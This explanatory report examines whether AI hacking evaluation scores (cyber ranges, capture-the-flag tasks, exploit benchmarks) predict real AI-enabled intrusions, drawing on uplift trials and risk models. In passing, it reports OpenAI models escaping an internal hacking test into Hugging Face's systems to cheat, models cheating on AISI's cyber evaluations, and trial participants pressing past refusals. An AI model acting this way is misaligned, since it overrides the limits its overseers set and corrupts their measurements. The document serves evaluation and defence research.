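# Checking AI hacking test scores against real AI-enabled intrusions

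## What a hacking test score claims, and what would count as checking it

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can hack into computer systems. These tests are a kind of capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do under controlled conditions, and the scores are used to estimate how much harm a model could enable. Since 2023, developers and security firms have also published accounts of real attackers who used AI. These accounts are outcome data, or records of what attackers did in the world. With both kinds of evidence, researchers can ask whether the scores forecast anything about real attacks.

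The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, on a cyber range, which is a simulated network where a model must carry out a whole multi-step attack. This range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model took over the entire network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the range before.

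Anthropic detected the earlier break-in in mid-September 2025. A group that it considers Chinese and state-sponsored was using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. What can we learn about the score from this campaign?

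The two success rates measure different things. AISI's model succeeded in three of ten attempts, or 30 percent, and the attackers succeeded about 15 percent of the time if "a handful" means four or five. But AISI gave its model access to the network at the outset, and the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while the attackers had to get into live organisations first. The attackers also picked the targets and approved the important steps, whereas AISI's model worked alone. Anthropic names no model version, and the version can make a large difference. A few weeks after the first test, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts.

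No model had completed The Last Ones when the campaign ran, but real intrusions still succeeded. So a model that cannot finish an attack by itself can still be useful to people who step in where it gets stuck.

### Capability, uplift and risk

People discussing a score like 3 out of 10 often fail to distinguish between three claims: that the model can do the task, that it makes attackers more effective, and that more harm will follow.

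The first claim is about capability, and it is narrower than headlines suggest. AISI also measures the length of task that a model can handle. It estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection. That condition matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a score supports statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, and real targets do not come from that set.

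They also argue that a score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a test might have passed if the testers had set it up better. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws in one benchmark. After other researchers changed the scaffolding, the code and tools around a model that let it act in many steps, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt.

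Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker without it. A test of a model on its own doesn't include that comparison. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible. Every attacker starts with part of the ladder already built from money, expertise, staff and tools. An AI model adds rungs, and how much they matter depends on which ones were missing. A state hacking service that already employs good exploit writers may gain little from a model that would greatly help a beginner. The title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* is an uplift claim about one kind of attacker, the novice.

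In practice, "uplift" can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, defines it as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused" with AI than without. A student who can write working exploits only with AI's help has gained capability even if no one is harmed. Anthropic also sees only the attacker who has the AI, so its investigators have to judge, perhaps well, what that person would have managed without it.

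The third claim is about risk, meaning how much harm to expect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises benchmark papers for treating a completed task as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment in other fields involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a hacking skill to test identifies a hazard, and measuring the success rate helps estimate how often it will occur, but neither step measures the consequences.

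A simple formula keeps these apart:

**expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against some type of company, that 2 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate doubles the harm to $20 million. If a model instead leaves the success rate unchanged but is cheap enough to run that attackers make 5,000 attempts a year, the harm rises to $50 million. A test of how often the model succeeds would not have predicted that increase. Uplift here means the difference between the expected harm with AI and without it, and it varies by type of attacker.

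A hacking score is mainly evidence about the second factor. The number of attempts depends on motive, price, who can get hold of the model, and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers, account bans and access limits that keep a capable model from being misused. All the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 collection involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking activity on the Mythos models, which did so well on AISI's range, and it says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker. Harm per success depends largely on what the victim stores, how fast it notices the intrusion, and whether it has backups.

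The word "mainly" is needed because the factors are not independent. In the 2025 campaign, Claude Code worked on several targets in parallel while its operators did an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the work. A model that can do this raises both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attack has to get through several stages in a row, so its probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of getting through each one. An intrusion here means unauthorised access to a real computer system, which excludes much of what people call AI-enabled cybercrime. The earliest entry in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, is a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and another is a romance scam that used AI-made pictures of a film star. These are frauds against people, so a model's score at breaking into networks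 is irrelevant to them.

The definition includes one unusual case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The intrusion is fairly direct evidence that hacking skill carries over from a test to a working company's systems, but it is not evidence of uplift, since there was no attacker for the models to help.

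Most intrusions begin with reconnaissance, when the attacker finds out what systems the target has and where they look weak. The attacker then gains initial access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Once in, the attacker moves through the network, collecting more passwords and reaching more valuable machines. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the goal of the intrusion, usually theft or damage.

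Security analysts use a finer vocabulary for the same sequence. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts what attackers do into tactics (the aim of a step, such as gaining first access) and techniques (the way they achieve it). MITRE has an entry for the 2025 campaign, so the stages can be matched with what Claude Code did in it and with the catalogue's terms:

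| Stage | Claude Code's part in the 2025 campaign | Techniques in MITRE's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanned the targets' systems and listed their services | Active Scanning |
| First access | Found a flaw in a public-facing server, wrote an exploit and used it once a human had approved | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Movement inside the network | Took login credentials from configuration files and tried them on other systems | Unsecured Credentials; Valid Accounts |
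| Theft or damage | Copied data from databases and sorted it by intelligence value; a human approved what to take out | Data from Information Repositories; Exfiltration Over Web Service |

Anthropic gives timings for two stages of this work. Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, getting a foothold and looking around inside, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on that stage. Claude then spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

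Splitting an attack into stages shows how little of it a given test may cover. Suppose an attacker gets a first foothold in one target out of five, takes over three in ten of the networks entered, and gets the data out of half of those before a defender intervenes. The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 percent. (These numbers are invented too, except for the three in ten, which is borrowed from AISI.) A range like The Last Ones, where the model starts with access and nobody is defending, provides evidence about the middle figure. Many tests cover less than that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most evaluations test isolated skills instead of a full attack, and that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to targets whose code is hidden.

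### Predictive validity

A test score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the real outcome it is meant to stand for. A driving test, for example, is meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road, but it measures half an hour of parking and junctions with an examiner in the passenger seat. To find out whether it works, researchers would follow new drivers for some years and see whether those who passed with few faults have fewer crashes than those who barely passed.

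Even that is difficult. People who failed are not on the road, so nobody learns how they would have driven. Some drivers cover ten times the distance of others, so a raw count of crashes can make a careful commuter look worse than a reckless driver who rarely goes out. And if everyone gets full marks, the marks don't distinguish good drivers from bad ones.

Hacking tests have all of these problems. Developers may hold back or restrict the models that score highest. Outsiders rarely know the number of attempts, which is the equivalent of distance driven. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that two later models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network, which amounts to full marks. AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing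 existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, goes further, saying that existing tests cover only the barest fundamentals and that testers are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

Confirming a hacking score well would require comparing attackers of similar skill going after similar targets, some using a high-scoring model and others a low-scoring one. If the score has predictive validity, the first group should break in more often or get further. Nobody is going to run that experiment on real victims, so we have to rely on weaker evidence. One kind is a match between stages, where attackers give AI the kinds of work that models do well on in tests and keep the rest for themselves. Another is timing, where models show an ability in tests before it appears in real attacks. In February 2026, Bengio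 and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. That spring, Mythos Preview completed the hacking test The Last Ones unaided. In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first intrusion with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

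The order is right, but this is weak support for the score. The attackers' system combined several language models, and Otto's account names none of them. Its main technique was to study newly published software patches, work out which flaw each one fixed, and attack systems that still had that flaw. This is a way of gaining first access, whereas The Last Ones begins after first access has been gained.

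A high score would prove too alarming if attackers had the model for a long time and used it often, but broke in no more frequently than before. Low scores would prove too reassuring if low-scoring models kept turning up in successful intrusions, doing work that seemed beyond them based on the tests. The 2025 campaign is some evidence against taking an unfinished range to mean that a model poses no danger. It is much weaker evidence against AISI's tests themselves, because they measure what a model does alone, and the attackers in that campaign supervised the model.

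Much of the published record cannot show whether a hacking test score is accurate. If a restricted model appears in no attacks, the restrictions may be the reason, and its score could still be accurate. AI may cause a rise in reported attacks, but Bengio and colleagues observe that better detection would produce the same rise. An incident cannot be compared with a score unless someone identifies the model, and 170 of the 289 reports in *AI Hacking Incidents* do not name one.

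Still, there are 289 of them, whereas there are almost no biological attacks to check estimates of biological harm against when those estimates rest on test scores. Hacking happens entirely online, where a model can act directly on its target and an attacker who fails can try again the same day. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory work that, as CSIS points out, no model can supply.

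## Test scores and what developers inferred from them

Most published hacking scores come from four kinds of test: capture-the-flag challenges, tests on known software flaws, cyber ranges, and estimates of how long a task a model can handle. They measure different things, so they support different predictions about real attacks.

### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model has to break in and find the flag, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. The subset has 18 tasks for people with a technical background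 but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. A model tries each task several times, and its score at a level is its average success rate. Because the subset has only eight expert tasks, reliably solving one more adds 12.5 percentage points to the expert score.

A captured flag doesn't always show the skill the tester wanted to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that a model may have seen a challenge's published solution during training. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

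In tests on known flaws, the tester sets up software with a security hole that is already public, and the model has to produce a working attack on it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes an experiment by Fang and colleagues with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The model exploited 87 percent of a set of critical flaws when it had the published description of each one, but 7 percent when it didn't, because it could rarely find the flaw itself.

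In ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a full exploit. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. The best results Siddik lists are 157 cases (about 17 percent) for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 (about 13 percent) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview was first to finish, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. AISI reports how often a model finishes a range and how many steps it completes on average. The average distinguishes between models that never finish. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April 2026, averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

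Interpreting a failure also requires knowing where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. All range scores also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

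Finally, testers convert results into task lengths. AISI assigns each of its short tasks the time that a human expert would need. It timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. These times let it turn a model's successes and failures into a task length, such as the 16 minutes it estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the best models' task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the trend is:

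**task length after *m* months = task length now × 2^(*m* / doubling time in months)**

In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate, to about 45 minutes, and 5.9-fold at the second, to about an hour and a half.

### The record from 2023 to December 2026

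AISI has the longest public series of scores. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models up to late 2025, and the institute has added to the series since.

| Date | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best model tested | Apprentice tasks | Under 9% |
| Early 2024 | Best model tested | Apprentice tasks | Just over 10% |
| Late 2025 | Best models tested | Apprentice tasks | 50% |
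| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert CTFs | 73% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successful attempt |
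| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts |

No model had solved an expert-level task before April 2025, but within a year the expert score rose to 73 percent. Progress on ranges was slower. In late 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage range, but seldom the second or third.

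The rows of the table are not all comparable. For the results it charted, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the practitioner and expert tasks, and 2.5 million on the easier ones. Scores can also rise because testers improve their methods. AISI reports that two weeks of work on the scaffolding around one leading model raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, without any change to the model itself. Such work could explain some of the rise in scores since 2023, but it can hardly account for most of a rise from under 9 to 50 percent.

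Progress was faster than the trend in task length implied. Mythos Preview, released about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them, but the gap between an hour and a half and eight hours is too large to be explained by a few bad estimates. Since the trend failed to predict test scores a few months ahead, it is a weak basis for predicting attacks several years ahead.

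The newest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. To take over the network, a model has to find weaknesses the designers didn't know they had left. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

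Testers call a test saturated when the best models all get close to full marks. AISI's short tasks are saturated for the strongest models. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The Last Ones is saturated too, since GPT-5.6 Sol takes it over consistently. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so full marks on the older range did not reveal the large difference between it and the Astra models. Both Astra models get full marks on Zero Energy, so that range cannot show how they differ from each other. ExploitGym was not saturated in mid-2026, when no single model had solved even a fifth of its cases, but Siddik's figures predate the Astra models.

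AISI's ranges are also easier than many real networks. The Last Ones gives the model access, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has better security controls, but Thesis9 notes that it had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

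### What developers concluded

Developers use scores like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They set out the rules in frontier AI frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. Each framework names a threshold, usually a capability, and commits the developer to extra precautions once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum compiled its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Several refer to zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

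| Developer | Main cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice; automated exploitation of critical zero-day flaws before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud |
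| Microsoft ("high" level) | Meaningful uplift for people of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

A score can support claims about capability, uplift or risk, and these thresholds include all three. Meta's first threshold is about capability, and a good enough range could test it directly. Amazon's and Microsoft's are about uplift, so testing a model working alone gives only indirect evidence of whether it has reached them. Google DeepMind's is about risk, which a hacking score measures only in part. OpenAI's example is close to what Zero Energy measures, although someone still has to decide whether a simulated network with no one watching it is "reasonably hardened".

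Applying the thresholds takes a lot of judgement. Several require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning. Most also focus on attackers with little skill. The Forum says that frameworks generally don't set thresholds for what highly skilled, well-funded attackers might do with a model, even though those attackers may be able to cause the greatest harm. The 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a state-sponsored group, involved attackers of this kind.

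The Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should combine several tests with other information. Nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The Forum also lists benchmarks that its members cite in system cards and similar documents, which developers publish to describe a model and its tests. Some, like the CTF collection Cybench, are hacking tests. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. A high score there is evidence of programming skill, which a hacker needs, but it is not evidence of an intrusion.

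AISI inferred from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast.

Anthropic responded to the same model much more dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens any case for alarm that rests on the benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was exaggerating, because the benchmarks may have missed a real difference between the models, or both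 models may have been dangerous.

After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice makes sense even if the score poorly predicts the number of attacks, because better security also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

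### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has made the most detailed published attempt to build hacking tests out of real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it reduces the time, money or expertise an attack requires. Some stages of an attack have always required a lot of these, which kept many people from attempting it. A model that makes one of those stages easy should therefore matter more than one that helps with a stage that was already easy.

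The team first collected more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and coming from over 20 countries. Many of these "attempts" were small. Examples include researching a published flaw, adding encryption to malware, writing a more persuasive scam email, and working out how to install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing. The team combined this material with other records of major attacks and chose seven patterns that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

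- phishing, or tricking people with fake messages
- malware
- denial of service, or overwhelming a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

The team then looked for the expensive stages in each pattern. They made a first list from the records of Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and checked it by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts looked at thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and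 counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

Weaponisation, in which the attacker prepares the malware or exploit, was the biggest bottleneck, averaging 36 percent of the cost. Reconnaissance averaged 19 percent. These averages are unreliable because they come from so few attacks. The last stage, in which the attacker acts on their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but excluding one case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation, lowers that average to $16,500.

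The team then picked 50 challenges to match the bottlenecks. They came from a private collection owned by the testing company Pattern Labs, so the solutions were unlikely to be in models' training data. Google DeepMind ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on operational security, which means avoiding detection and identification, and 30 percent on developing malware, but only 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting flaws. With so few challenges in each group, one or two lucky solutions could change these figures a lot.

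Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) adds that tests had neglected how attackers hide and keep their access to a system, although AI could be especially useful for both. The conclusion about breakthrough capabilities fits a score of 11 out of 50. The claim about speed and scale needs more support, because the published results are success rates, and the team had to use its judgement to estimate an attacker's likely savings from them.

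Building tests from observed misuse makes them more relevant. A benchmark of random puzzles might measure a skill that no attacker needs, whereas this one focuses on work that attackers have tried to give to AI or that used to take them a lot of resources. But the team used the 12,000 cases to design the test, not to check its scores, and no one has shown that models with higher scores help attackers more. Similarly, if driving examiners studied crash reports and added night driving to their test, it would cover something that matters, but they still wouldn't know whether people who do well at it have fewer crashes.

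The cases couldn't serve as a check even if the team had kept them separate. They record attempts to use AI, and the paper does not report how many led to a successful intrusion. The AI activity came from Google's records of known hacking groups using Gemini, so it leaves out groups that Google hadn't identified and those that used other companies' models. Attackers also tend to ask a model for things it can already do, so a test based on their 2024 requests could easily miss what they would want from a much better model in 2026.

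### Predictions that real attacks could check

Hardly any of these scores came with an explicit forecast, but they imply some. The tests on known flaws imply that AI should shorten the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack that uses it, an interval security firms can measure. Since GPT-4 did much worse without a description of the flaw, AI's effect on attacks should also have appeared earlier for published flaws than for zero-day ones.

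The range results imply that an attacker who can get a model like Mythos Preview to cooperate could have it take over a small, poorly defended network. After Zero Energy, the same should hold for some better-defended networks. These predictions are about what is possible, so a few well-documented cases could confirm them, but an absence of cases might only mean that safeguards are stopping attackers.

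If models have crossed the uplift thresholds, people with little training should be carrying out intrusions that used to require experts. To check this, investigators have to know who the attacker was and what that person could do without AI. Experiments with human participants can directly measure how much more people can do with AI.

Google DeepMind's results support the more detailed prediction that attackers using the models of early 2025 would work faster and on more targets, but would not carry out new kinds of attack. They would also get more help with staying hidden and writing malware than with exploiting flaws. Attacks from late 2026 would not be a fair test of this prediction, because the models were far stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash by then.

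In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap held, a model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview should have become available for download between August and November 2026, and attackers could have used it with few effective safeguards. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not reproduce Mythos Preview's sudden jump, which would make the delay longer. Price could also matter, since a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

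None of these predictions includes the number of attacks to expect or the amount of damage they would do. Some researchers have built models to estimate these figures from test scores.

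## Experiments with people and models that turn scores into forecasts

Researchers have tried two ways of linking hacking scores to attacks. One is to give people an AI model and measure how much more they can do with it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments human uplift studies and note that they increasingly influence decisions about releasing models. The other is to ask experts how attacks would change if a model reached a certain score, and to calculate the expected harm from their answers. The experiments produce measurements, but they can only test existing models with volunteers, which excludes most criminals. Experts can estimate the effect of any model on any attacker, though their estimates are educated guesses.

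### People hacking with and without AI

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, and the rest were in control groups without it.

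The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading up to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI tools were chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

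A rough calculation shows how little a trial of this size can rule out. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them. If 30 percent of the novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48 percent with it (assumed rates that reproduce the 18-point gap), the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly minus 3 to plus 39 points. That range includes both no effect and a more than doubled chance of finishing.

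Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison likely understates the speedup for novices slightly, because some who finished with AI would presumably not have finished without it, and they were probably among the slower ones.

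Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases their success rate.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups to get past the refusal. The trial therefore reflects what an ordinary user could get from these products more closely than AISI's range scores do.

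A month after the trial came out, some of the same researchers published a rerun that suggested its main result was already out of date. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and the help of a chatbot. In the rerun, the researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

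The rerun used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show which change mattered more. It also included no novices. The claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do this depends on novices prompting it about as well as the researchers did, which seems likely given how simple the prompts were. One of the agents used progress that a different model had already made on a target, so the time and cost figures may be slightly too low.

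RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This forecast is almost specific enough to check, but it gives no number. It applies only to systems that nobody is actively defending, because the challenges had no defenders.

Other experiments disagree about who gains most. *Script kiddie* is slang for an attacker who relies on tools written by others. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, each divided into steps. Those who had help with code got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps captures partial progress that counting finished attacks would miss. The study also found that models rarely refuse when a user asks for one step at a time.

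In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the teams with AI completed more of the challenges they faced. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot while less-skilled teams did worse. The RAND trial found the opposite pattern, and its estimates were higher for novices. The trial is better evidence about cause because its participants did not choose their group, while NeuroGrid teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Both patterns could still be real, since setting up and supervising an agent in NeuroGrid took some skill.

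In an early experiment from June 2023, people with different levels of experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. Search engines were a sensible comparison because real attackers without AI can use them too. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) combined the experiment with a review of published work and concluded that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers, most notably with social engineering (manipulating people).

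Student hacking competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University provide a longer record. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of results and found a 43-point gap in improvement rates between students from before and after AI tools arrived. In 2026, the median time to a first hard solution was five minutes. They conclude that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. Nobody assigned students to use or avoid AI, so other changes over those years could explain part of these results. But if attackers are similar, many would lose most of their new ability when an AI developer bans their account.

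### SaferAI's ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for relying on experts instead of trials. Nobody can run a realistic trial with state spies attacking a weapons manufacturer, and no trial can include a model that doesn't exist yet. The paper's six-step method comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

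The team first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. The team worked one out with human experts. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems, and demands a ransom.

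The second step uses the usual formula for expected harm (attempts × probability of success × harm per success), but the team splits attempts into the number of gangs and the attempts per gang per year. This distinguishes AI that brings in new attackers from AI that helps existing ones attack more often. The team divides the probability of success into stages, which are the necessary tactics in MITRE ATT&CK.

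The third step is to estimate a baseline for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. The team estimated that 10 such gangs exist and that each makes 200 attempts a year. It calculated the probability of success by multiplying estimates for nine tactics: getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, moving through it, collecting data, keeping control of the malware, getting the data out, and encrypting the systems.

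0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

That makes 2,000 attempts and 128 successful attacks a year. Each successful attack costs about $815,000, with $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, an average that includes the majority of victims who don't pay. The total is about $102 million a year.

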